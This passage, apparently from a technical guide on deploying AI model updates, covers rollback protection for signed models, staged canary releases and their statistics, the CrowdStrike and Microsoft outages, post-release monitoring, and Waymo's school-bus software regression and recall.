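An old model can have a valid signature and a known flaw. If devices accepted it, an attacker could replace a corrected scam detector with last year's version and then use scam pages that it misses. TUF's documentation calls this a rollback attack, although here the attacker, not the operator, causes the return to the old version. To prevent it, each device stores the version number of its installed model and rejects any model with a lower number.

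Uptane numbers each version of the signed list of files, which stops an attacker from resending an old list. It also gives each file a release counter, which stops someone who has stolen the Director's keys from putting an obsolete file on a new list.

The same rule could stop a developer from restoring an earlier model. Reissuing the old weights under a new number solves this. Suppose model 7 worked well and model 8 is faulty. The developer signs a new manifest that gives model 7's weights the number 9, and devices running model 8 accept it because 9 is higher than 8. The weights haven't changed, so their hash still matches the version that passed the tests, and a device that kept a copy may not need to download them again. The new manifest should also restore the thresholds, prompts and add-ons that worked with model 7.

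In Uptane, raising a release counter requires the offline keys, so restoring an earlier model may have to wait for several people to sign. Uptane advises carmakers not to avoid this delay by never raising the counters, because someone who stole the Director's keys could then install any earlier file. It recommends raising a counter only when vehicles must not return to earlier versions. If models 7 and 8 are both safe enough to use, they can have the same counter value, and the Director can switch between them immediately. Once a developer finds a dangerous fault in model 7, its replacement should get a higher value.

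If the newest update crashes or fails a check, Moran and colleagues also allow a SUIT device to revert on its own to the next most recent valid manifest, although some high-security systems should stop instead. This helps when a model fails to load, but not when it runs normally and makes bad decisions.

A thief with the right keys can issue an enormous version number so that devices refuse every later update. In The Update Framework, the developer can recover by replacing the timestamp and snapshot keys. Devices then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files, which contain the false numbers, and accept normal version numbers again.

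Before each release, developers can prepare to restore the previous model. Before sending out model 8, the key holders can sign a manifest that lists model 7's weights as number 9, and keep it offline. If model 8 fails at night, staff can publish the manifest without waiting for the key holders. If it succeeds, the next model takes number 10. The spare manifest should have an expiry date, because model 7 may later turn out to have a flaw too.

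## Releasing the update in stages

A signed candidate that has passed every test can still fail on real devices. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on the software development life cycle (SDLC), cites an interview study whose title quotes a practitioner: "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". A staged rollout is meant to keep the first failures small.

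### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to update 1,000,000 phones.

1. Choose the groups. The first is the canary group, here 10,000 phones. Another 10,000 stay on the current model for comparison. Later stages might take the update to 10% of the fleet, then half, then everyone.
2. Fix the measures and stopping rules. Before seeing any results, the team writes down what it will measure, how much worse is too much, and who can stop the release. People who have worked on an update for months can find an excuse for almost any bad number afterwards.
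3. Release the update to the canary group.
4. Wait. Engineers call this the bake time. It should usually include at least one weekend, because people use their phones differently then.
5. Compare the canary group with the comparison group over the same days. Comparing it with its own results from the week before would confuse the update with a holiday or a heatwave.
6. Expand to the next group, or stop and go back.

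Microsoft normally releases changes to its cloud services through five groups, or "rings", over several days, according to TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*. The first ring holds no customer data, the next contains only Microsoft's own users, and customers come last.

### Who should be in the canary group

Releasing an update to staff first is a sensible way to find obvious faults, but staff devices are poor evidence of how it will behave across the fleet. Suppose 20% of the fleet's phones are old, and the update crashes 5% of old phones and no new ones. If the developer tests it on 1,000 staff phones and only 10 are old, there is a 60% chance that none will crash. Among 1,000 phones drawn at random from the fleet, about 200 would be old and about 10 would crash.

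Enthusiasts who volunteer for early versions mislead in other ways. They know something has changed, they restart a device that misbehaves, and they tolerate problems that would make other people give up. New devices have healthy batteries and plenty of free storage, so a model that runs out of memory on a four-year-old phone may run well on a new one.

The developer should therefore draw the canary group at random. One way is to hash each device's ID together with the release name, convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, and select the devices whose number is below 0.01. Because the hash includes the release name, each release goes first to a different group of devices.

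A random 1% can still contain too few devices from a small slice. If 2,000 of the phones use a particular language, about 20 will be in the canary group. A fault that affects 1% of phones using that language would have only an 18% chance of appearing on any of those 20. With 300 such phones in the canary group, the chance would be 95%. So the developer should draw at random within each slice, take a larger share of the small ones, and give those devices less weight in the overall average. The drawback is that people in small slices will more often be among the first to receive an update.

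Even a randomly selected group can become biased once the update starts installing. Phones install updates when they are charging and on Wi-Fi, so the first few thousand to install one are the best-connected. Comparing them with phones that haven't installed it would partly compare good Wi-Fi with bad. The developer can avoid this by comparing all the phones assigned to each group, whether or not they have installed the update. They can also reinstall the current model on the comparison group, so that both groups go through a download and a restart.

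Robotaxis are harder to compare because they affect each other. If updated cars stop too often, cars on the old model get stuck behind them, so both groups look worse and the difference between them shrinks. Updating every car in one city and comparing that city with another avoids this, but leaves only a few cities to compare.

### How many devices, and for how long

If each exposure has an independent probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n exposures is

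(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If a harm occurs with probability p per device-day, the chance of seeing no cases in n device-days falls to 5% when n = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 device-days, the developer needs about 300,000 device-days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A canary group of 10,000 devices reaches that total in 30 days, and a group of 100,000 reaches it in three.

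The average number of people harmed is about three in both trials, but the larger group is riskier if the fault is much more common than expected. If it turns out to be 1,000 times as common, the larger group will have about 1,000 cases on the first day and the smaller one about 100.

A similar calculation can set the size of the next stage. In *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) set a fixed limit on total harm. After each stage, their algorithm revises its estimate of the update's effect, then chooses the largest group that is unlikely to push the total past that limit. In a simplified example, a developer will accept 100 broken phones in total and is confident before release that the update breaks at most 1 phone in 100. The first stage can then include 10,000 phones. If none of them break, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, and the next stage can include about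 330,000.

All this assumes that one case is enough to recognise the problem. Often the harm already happens under the current model, and the developer has to find out whether it has become more common. That takes far more data. With two groups of equal size, a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting a true increase, the number of events to expect in the comparison group is roughly

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [2(√R − 1)²],

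where R is the ratio of the new rate to the old. To detect a doubling (R = 2), m is about 23. Ten thousand devices with one event per 100,000 device-days have one event every ten days, so the trial takes about 230 days. By then, the canary group would have had about 46 cases. A 50% increase would take more than two years to detect.

The developer can shorten the trial to about 115 days by comparing the canary group with the entire rest of the fleet, whose collision rate has almost no random error. Tracking a more common warning sign, such as hard braking, shortens it further. If hard braking happens once in 100 device-days, 10,000 cars produce 100 cases a day, and a doubling would show within hours. This is useful only if hard braking rises and falls with collisions.

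The developer can also adjust the results using data it already has on each device. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) applies this to a canary test at a streaming company and finds that it clearly shortens the test. In general, if a measurement taken before the update has a correlation of 0.7 with the same measurement afterwards, adjusting for it removes about half the variance, so the test needs about half as many devices.

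### Looking at the results every day

Teams will want to check the results before 230 days have passed, but an ordinary 5% significance test gives a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the team uses it once. If the team tests after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 14%. With 20 tests it is about 25%, and with no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is eventually certain.

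Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe this problem at Netflix, where developers repeatedly ran tests meant to be used only once, hoping to catch faults early. Waiting for the planned end of the test isn't a good answer either, because a serious fault would keep doing harm until then.

Sequential tests allow any number of looks. A simple one works like this. If the update has changed nothing and the groups are equal, the next event is equally likely to come from either. If the update has doubled the rate, two thirds of events come from the canary group. The developer starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every event:

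- An event in the canary group multiplies the score by (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3.
- An event in the comparison group multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3.

When the update is harmless, these two multipliers average exactly 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks it. The developer stops the rollout if the score reaches 20. Eleven canary events in a row would be enough, as would 20 canary events against 6 in the comparison group.

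In the example with 10,000 devices in each group, if the fault rate has truly doubled, the score takes about 180 days on average to reach 20. This is only a modest improvement on the fixed test's 230 days. The gain is much larger when the fault is worse than expected. If the rate has risen tenfold, the score reaches 20 in about 13 days, when a fixed test would still have months to run.

This score is a one-sided relative of the sequential probability ratio test. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019), from Uber, uses a variant of that test to watch for faults and a second algorithm to determine when to move to a larger group.

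An average can hide occasional slow responses. Suppose the old model always responds in 200 milliseconds, and the new one takes 190 milliseconds 99% of the time and 1,190 the rest, so both average 200. Netflix had the same concern about the delay between pressing play and the start of a film, since a long delay matters most to people whose connections are already slow. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of delays. If F_a(x) is the share of delays no longer than x under the old version and F_b(x) is the share under the new one, their test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that F_b(x) is below F_a(x) for at least one x.

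Because the method is so general, it needs many measurements. In its simplest form, where the data are checked only once, the margin of error around each curve is √(ln(4/α)/(2n)), where α is the false-alarm rate and n is the number of independent measurements in each group. Showing that 1% of responses have become very slow requires both margins to fit inside a gap of 0.01, which takes about 88,000 measurements per group. A developer who already knows that any response over a second is unacceptable would do better to count those responses directly.

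A sequential test also needs a way to end when nothing is wrong. Lindon and colleagues add a rule that stops the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter. A team that tests 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It should therefore make each test stricter, for example by requiring a score of 400 instead of 20.

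The developer should pause the rollout immediately after a single case of the worst kinds of harm, such as an updated car hitting a pedestrian in circumstances where the old model would probably have stopped.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The best-known argument for staging is the outage caused by an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon, a security program that companies install on their computers. On Windows, Falcon includes a driver that runs inside the core of the operating system, so if the driver crashes, the whole machine goes down. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New releases of the program carry its code and AI models, while small content files sent between releases carry new rules for spotting attacks. The outage came from one of these content files, not from a retrained model.

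In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels programs use to communicate with each other. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch for five months, because every rule until then had used a wildcard, which matches any value, for the 21st input, so the program never had to look at it.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st input. When Falcon went to read that input, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

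Several checks could have stopped the file:

- Automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st input.
- A stress test had passed in the company's test environment, but with a different rule.
- The program that validates new content assumed that Falcon would supply 21 inputs, so it approved the file.
- Several earlier files of the same type had worked on customers' machines.

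CrowdStrike didn't run the new rules in the actual interpreter before releasing them, and it didn't release them in stages. It had designed content files so that it could respond to new attacks quickly, and customers had no way to delay them. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and many needed repair by hand.

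Staging would almost certainly have caught the fault. Machines crashed as soon as Windows next passed Falcon a message of the relevant type, so detecting the fault would not have required a long trial or careful statistics. If the file had gone first to one machine in a thousand, about 8,500 machines would have crashed.

A crashed computer can't report that it has crashed, so the developer has to treat missing reports as a possible sign of failure. CrowdStrike says that the number of Falcon installations online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the fleet's total could look normal even if every device in a 1% canary group stopped reporting. The alarm has to compare the share of canary devices still reporting with the same share in the comparison group.

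After the outage, CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. The company now tests every new rule using a specific value for each input. New rules go first to a canary group and then to successively larger rings, with time to collect telemetry after each step. Customers can choose where and when to accept new rules.

The same applies to small parts of a model update, such as a new threshold or prompt. These can change a fleet's behaviour as much as new weights can, but their size makes it tempting to send them to everyone. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes putting every change to a cloud-served model, including new serving software or hardware, through the same offline, shadow and canary stages. However, model faults will usually be harder to see than CrowdStrike's.

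### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Microsoft did stage the change that disabled much of Microsoft 365 on 12 November 2026. The change was also to ordinary software, on Microsoft's own servers. In July, the company began installing a Windows fix on its network gateway servers, which pass traffic to Outlook and other services. According to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the fix "went through safe deployment" and reached every region over several weeks. It then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

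The fix contained a defect that made processes inside a server compete for the same locked resource. Under a heavy enough load, the server used up its processor time and memory and stopped responding. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the failure: reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from Teams to the same gateways, and the North American daily peak. Microsoft considers all three normal, even in combination. The preliminary report attributed the reduced capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, which had taken nearly 14% of capacity out of service, while the final report attributes it to planned maintenance.

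Teams traffic moved about 15 hours before the main failure, and isolated servers began to fail. When American traffic peaked, automatic systems moved traffic from the failing servers to healthy ones, which had the same defect and also failed. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. A separate fault prevented the gaps between regions from containing the failure. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours.

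Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they used weaker machines. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that competition for the lock is worse on newer servers with more processor cores. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) adds that the company usually tests on older systems because it expects them to fail first. That is normally a reasonable guess, but testing only on older machines leaves out part of the fleet, as does trying an update only on new phones.

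A longer canary stage probably wouldn't have helped, since the whole fleet had in effect been a canary group for three months. The 3/p rule applies to independent exposures, and servers that share traffic on the same day aren't independent. If the dangerous combination arises on one day in 100, a trial needs about 300 days for a 95% chance of including it, whether it covers ten servers or ten thousand. Similarly, a driving model released in July may not encounter snow for months, however many cars run it.

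Small stages also hide faults that depend on how many devices have the update. When a few servers lock up, the others absorb their traffic and the incident looks minor. It becomes a cascade only when most of the others have the defect too. Similarly, a new model that sent robotaxis to charge at the same hour could cause no trouble in 1% of the fleet but leave too few chargers once every robotaxi had it.

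To find such faults before release, developers have to deliberately create the conditions that cause them, for example by testing every type of hardware at peak load with part of the capacity switched off. A staged release is unlikely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody uses during the trial, or bad advice that causes harm over months.

The staging system can itself be faulty. In an earlier Microsoft outage described by TechRadar, a hidden defect made the release system misread its instructions and send a change to all the rings at once. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* describes another, in which a software defect let a faulty configuration get past the safety checks. A device can add some independent protection by refusing any update whose signed manifest doesn't list the device's group.

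### When a fix is urgent

During a staged rollout, most of the fleet keeps running the old version. This delay usually matters little when the improvement is small, although canary releases lowered net utility in most of the tests by Sadeghian and colleagues. If the old version has a dangerous fault, the delay can lead to injuries or let attackers in.

Releasing an update to every device at once is also dangerous. In September 2026, Microsoft's monthly batch of 974 security updates caused unexpected stability problems, and the company had to issue an emergency fix (Harper, 2026, *Microsoft Issues Emergency Windows Fix After Patch Tuesday Chaos*). CrowdStrike released its content files quickly because their purpose was urgent.

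An urgent security fix should go through the same stages as a routine update, but much faster, because the first few hours of staging catch the worst faults. Suppose attackers are breaking into 100 of a fleet's 1,000,000 devices each day. The developer sends the fix to 1% of devices, waits an hour, sends it to 10%, waits three more hours and sends it to everyone. The delay allows about 15 extra break-ins. Suppose also that the fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling every device that installs it, and that this would be obvious within an hour. Staging then prevents an average of 990 devices from being disabled. A 30-day canary stage would allow about 3,000 break-ins, and the extra time would catch only subtler faults. The stopping rules for an urgent fix should cover only crashes, devices that stop reporting, and severe harm.

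Releasing a security fix in stages can put the devices still waiting for it in more danger than before. As soon as the canary group has the fix, an attacker can obtain a copy, compare it with the old version and work out what was wrong, though this is easier with code than with model weights. This is a reason to keep the later stages short once the first has gone well.

The developer might also reasonably want to send the fix first to the devices most at risk, such as cars in a city with many flooded roads. Because those devices differ from the rest, a small random group should receive the fix at the same time to show how it behaves elsewhere.

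A developer can often separate the urgent part of a fix from the risky part. When a Waymo car encountered a flooded road in April 2026, the company responded that same day by restricting where its cars could drive. Such a restriction is simpler to check than new weights, and it gives the developer time to release the retrained model in stages.

Letting customers choose when to update, as CrowdStrike now does, protects those that can't risk a crash during the day, such as hospitals. But some customers will wait for others to go first. If these are mostly large organisations, the early groups will again be unrepresentative of the fleet, and the organisations with the most to lose will wait longest for the fix to a known flaw.

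## Detecting harm after release

A staged rollout can miss faults, so the developer has to keep monitoring after it ends, usually without knowing whether each of the model's decisions was right. Few people report scams that a detector missed, and a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone leaves no damage to investigate.

### Evidence when the true answers are missing

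| Signal | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and injuries | The worst harm, usually with good records | Dangerous behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone yet |
| Overrides, such as a driver braking or a user deleting a suggestion | Mistakes that someone noticed in time | Mistakes that nobody noticed |
| Complaints and traffic citations | Kinds of harm that the developer never thought to measure | People who don't know whom to tell |
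| Distribution of outputs | Sudden changes across the fleet, within hours | Errors that cancel out |
| Disagreement with a reference model | Individual cases worth checking | Mistakes that both models make |
| Audited random samples | The overall error rate, including mistakes that nobody suspected | Very rare events, and cases that the auditors misjudge |

Even a crash can be hard to interpret. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver, according to the company's model, would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If this is right, the car braked better than a person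 would have. That doesn't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed there, and NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools.

Override rates depend on drivers as well as on the model. If drivers come to trust a system and watch the road less, they override it less often, so the system appears safer even as the danger grows. In a driverless car, the nearest equivalent to an override is a request for remote assistance, in which the car's software sends a question to a person in an office.

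The share of cases that a model flags can stay the same while the model gets much worse. Suppose a share π of web pages are scams, and a detector catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of honest pages. It then flags

πs + (1 − π)f

of all pages. With π = 1%, s = 80% and f = 0.2%, that is 0.998%. If an update lowers s to 60% and raises f to 0.4%, it is 0.996%. The update has doubled both the missed scams and the false warnings, but the total number of warnings has hardly changed.

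Comparing the device's model with a reference model case by case gives the developer more detail. The reference might be a large model in a data centre that processes a sample of uploaded inputs. Let d be the share of cases on which the two models disagree, and e the reference model's error rate. If each case has one right answer, at least one model is wrong whenever they disagree. When they agree, the device's model is wrong only if the reference is wrong too. The device model's error rate is therefore between d − e and d + e. If the models disagree on 8% of cases and the reference is wrong on 3%, the device model's error rate is between 5% and 11%. Agreement is weaker evidence that both models are right than it may seem, because the language models that Kim and colleagues tested often chose the same wrong answer.

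Audits avoid this problem if the auditors are reliable, but they are expensive. The developer can get a more precise estimate from the same number of audits by checking a larger share of the cases where the models disagree, then weighting the results to match the fleet. Suppose the models disagree on 5% of cases, and the device's model is wrong on 60% of those and on 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 3.95%. Auditing 500 disagreements and 500 agreements estimates this rate with a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.62 for 1,000 cases chosen at random. Random selection would need about 2,000 cases to match that precision. The developer still has to audit some agreements, because about a quarter of the errors occur when the models agree.

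### Separating an update from a change in the world

Suppose a robotaxi company releases an update in the week that schools reopen, and hard braking increases. With more children and buses on the streets, some increase would have happened anyway. A holdback group, which stays on the old model, shows how much:

| Hard braking per 1,000 miles | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated cars | 5.0 | 7.0 | +2.0 |
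| Holdback cars | 5.4 | 6.6 | +1.2 |

The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

(7.0 − 5.0) − (6.6 − 5.4) = 0.8.

The update accounts for 0.8 of the increase and the start of term for the other 1.2. A developer who looked only at the updated cars would have blamed the update for all 2.0. Comparing the groups only after the release would have put the update's effect at 0.4, because the updated cars braked less often than the others before the release.

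The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. This is reasonable if the developer chooses the holdback cars at random, but not if they all come from a district with no schools. The developer also has to decide whether the outside change adds to the rate or multiplies it. If reopening schools multiplied hard braking by 6.6/5.4, or about 1.22, the updated cars would have reached 6.1 without the update, and the update's effect would be 0.9.

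Subtracting a car's measurement from before the release also adds that measurement's noise. If a car's figures before and after have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the change is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the later figure alone. With randomly chosen groups, the subtraction makes the estimate more precise only when ρ is above 0.5. It may well be that high for hard braking in privately owned cars, since drivers keep their habits. Crashes are so rare that a car's record last month is almost no help in predicting this month's, so the developer would do better to compare the two groups' crash rates after the release.

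The fleet may be unsafe even if the estimate is zero, because both groups may have the same fault, such as one that was already in the old model or one in a map that all the cars use.

### Small losses that add up

If the holdback group moves to the new model after each trial, developers can use it to measure only the latest update's effect. Suppose a developer accepts any update that lowers accuracy on a slice by no more than 0.5 points compared with the previous version. A speech model starts at 90% accuracy on one accent, and each of the next ten updates lowers that by 0.4 points. Every update passes, but accuracy falls to 86%, so people with that accent encounter 40% more errors than they did at the start.

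A limit of 0.1 points per update would be safer, but few slices have enough test cases to enforce it. If exactly one of the two versions is right on 5% of 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 0.7 points. Reducing it to 0.05 points would take 200,000 cases. The accumulated loss is much easier to measure. If exactly one of the first and last versions is right on 12% of the 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 1.1 points, which is small enough to detect a 4-point loss.

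The developer should therefore make three comparisons for each candidate:

- The last version, to find sudden regressions.
- A fixed reference model, such as the first version approved for the service, with a limit on the total loss. With a limit of 1 point, the third update in this example would fail, because the total would reach 1.2.
- Fixed requirements that don't depend on any earlier model. These might be at least 88% accuracy on every accent, or stopping correctly for every school bus in a set of simulated encounters.

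The developer should choose a reference model in advance rather than use the best past score on each slice, which is partly luck. If ten versions are all 90% accurate and the developer scores each on a fresh set of 1,000 cases, the highest score will typically be about 1.5 points too high. An equally good candidate would then seem to have regressed. The developer should also keep the software needed to run the reference model, so that they can test it on new recordings as well as old ones.

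Concept drift makes a fixed reference misleading. If a new traffic law changes the right answer in 3% of a slice's cases, a candidate that follows the new law will score up to 3 percentage points worse on the old labels. The developer has to relabel those cases and score both models again. Requirements can also vary by place. Blad notes that every US state requires cars travelling in either direction to stop for a school bus on a two-lane road without a median, but that the rules for wider roads differ by state.

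Replacing the reference whenever a candidate fails would soon turn the check into a comparison with the last version. It is safer to change only the affected cases and record why they changed and who approved it. This is harder when users' preferences change, because no document shows the new right answer or when it took effect.

### Waymo's school-bus regression

In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traces a dangerous change in its cars' behaviour to a single software release, dated 20 August 2025. The driving software includes features that keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, these features could lead a car waiting for a stopped school bus to calculate that it might be in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's lights were still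 flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo says the features hadn't caused this problem before the release.

The timeline below combines the recall report with NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and the Austin Independent School District's letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025).

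| Date in 2025 | Event | Who noticed or acted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the faulty release | Waymo |
| Mid-September | Broad deployment of the release | Waymo |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on too early | Waymo's field monitoring |
| 22 September | A car drives around a stopped bus in Atlanta while children are getting off | Someone with a phone camera, then the news media |
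| 25 September | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault | Local authorities |
| October | Engineers study a rise in the rate of such events and find the cause | Waymo |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | NHTSA, after a media report |
| 29 October | Austin's school district writes to Waymo after its cameras record 12 illegal passings | Schools |
| 30 October | Decision to release a hotfix outside the normal schedule | Waymo's Field Safety Committee |
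| 5–17 November | Staged release of the hotfix to all 3,067 affected vehicles | Waymo |
| 20 November | The district reports 19 passings and demands a pause in service at school travel times | Schools |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the recall report | Waymo |

The recall report doesn't give the location of the first known event, so it is unclear whether the two entries for 22 September are the same incident. Waymo only later identified that event as the first. Thirty-eight days after the event, Waymo decided to release the hotfix, and the last car had the new software 18 days later.

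Waymo reports no collisions from its cars passing school buses, so monitoring crashes alone would not have detected the problem. Travis Pickford, the school district's assistant police chief, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers hadn't reported it either. The district discovered how serious the problem was when it reviewed its footage after the Atlanta incident.

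The footage came from stop-arm cameras, which record vehicles that pass a stopped bus. The cameras provided an outside check on Waymo's cars, but only where they were installed. Los Angeles's school district told Blad it had no documented incidents, which could mean Waymo's cars behaved better there or that nobody recorded their mistakes.

The start of the school year made the fault harder to measure. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, Austin's first day of school was 19 August, one day before the release. The number of illegal passings would probably have risen even with the old software, because the cars were meeting more school buses. To isolate the update's effect, Waymo needed the rate of illegal passings per stopped bus, preferably from cars running the old and new software at the same time. Its recall report mentions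 increased rates but gives no figures. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator NHTSA asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which software version was running in each incident and how Waymo had learned of it.

The August release may not explain every passing. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone counted 19 passings between 19 August and 14 November. Some of the others may have happened before the car received the new software, had another cause or led to no citation. Blad reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, so some of those may also predate the release.

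### What happened after the fix

Waymo told the public about improvements before all its cars had the hotfix. In October, a spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that the company had already made improvements related to stopping for school buses and would add more in its next release. On 5 November, Waymo assured Austin's school district that software updates were in place. The district then recorded five more cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses by 14 November and concluded that the updates weren't working. Waymo didn't finish installing the hotfix until 17 November, so the cars involved may have been running the old software.

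Outsiders couldn't check which version a car had. On 24 November, a week after the rollout finished, the director of NHTSA's defects office was still asking Waymo whether it had developed or installed a suitable fix (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Later incidents are better evidence that a problem remained. Blad reported that on 19 December a Waymo car in Austin moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting school bus. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 violations in Austin by mid-January. It also describes a four-hour test in early December, in which the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers and Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed the test.

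These counts are too small to show how much the hotfix helped. Austin recorded 19 passings in the 12 weeks to 14 November, or about 1.5 a week, and five more in the nearly nine weeks to mid-January. If three of those later weeks were holidays, the rate fell to about 0.9 per school week. Even without any improvement, the chance that five or fewer of the 24 passings would fall in the later period is about 18%. Changes in the number of Waymo cars on Austin's roads would also affect the comparison.

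At least one later passing involved a human mistake. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator. Correcting the August fault wouldn't necessarily prevent this kind of failure. The developer would also have to test the questions its cars send and the people who answer them.

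Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and human drivers often do this. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passings a year in the United States. Waymo said its updated cars performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The company refused to suspend service at school travel times.

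The public figures don't show whether Waymo's cars passed stopped buses more often than other vehicles did. When NewsNation reported the 19 Waymo passings, Austin had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August, so Waymo accounted for about 0.3% of them. Its cars were passing more often than other vehicles only if they made up less than 0.3% of encounters with stopped buses, and Waymo hasn't published that share.

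In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects to Waymo defending itself with its overall safety record while it continues to put schoolchildren in avoidable danger. The objection is reasonable because a low average rate of pedestrian injuries doesn't excuse leaving a known fault in place. That rate also doesn't show whether the hotfix worked.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the fix in an earlier recall was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*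 (2026).

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

Waymo acknowledges that the August release led to the fault and says that every affected car had the fix by 17 November 2025. School cameras recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses after that date. NHTSA is still investigating whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The cause could be the original fault, a different software fault, remote assistants or some combination of these.

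The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in broad use for only about nine weeks, while the period after the fix could be much longer. If there were 40 incidents in those nine weeks and 60 in the next 50 weeks, the weekly rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.2. Even then, children would still be exposed to a danger that the recall was supposed to remove.

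Waymo's reply is also limited evidence. Citations require someone to record the passing and the authorities to act on it, and the months since March include the summer holidays. Waymo's statement and NHTSA's could both be true, in which case any later incidents that led to citations happened between mid-November and March, when every affected car already had the fix.

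## Rolling back, switching off and restricting use

When monitoring suggests that an update is hurting people, the developer usually has to act before anyone knows the cause. Restoring the old model is the best-known response, but other responses can be quicker or disrupt users less.

### Six responses

| Response | When it fits | Speed | Cost | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt further installation | Any suspected fault | Minutes | Waiting devices miss the update's benefits | Devices that check for a cancellation just before installing |
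| Disable a feature | One feature causes the harm, and people can manage without it | Minutes, for devices that are online | The feature, and any protection it gives | An off switch separate from the model |
| Restrict where or when devices operate | The harm occurs in conditions that the developer can define | Minutes to a day | Service in those conditions, and new data from them | Limits that staff can change without changing the weights |
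| Restore the old model | The old version doesn't have the fault | Minutes with a stored copy, days if devices must download it | Every improvement in the update | A stored copy and data that the old version can read |
| Send a corrected version | Engineers know the cause | Days to weeks | Little, if the fix works | Tests that reproduce the fault, and a fast release process |
| Stop the devices | The harm is severe and nothing narrower will contain it | Minutes | The whole service | A safe way to stop, and staff to collect stranded devices |

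Halting installation causes so little disruption that staff should do it as soon as they seriously suspect a problem with the update. It does not help devices that already have the update, so it is rarely enough alone.

A narrow response may not be enough. According to NHTSA, Waymo's flood recall concerned cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. Despite the map changes and weather limits of April 2026, the company had to suspend all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported. A map can keep cars away from roads that the developer knows will flood, but other places can flood too.

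### Building a rollback that works

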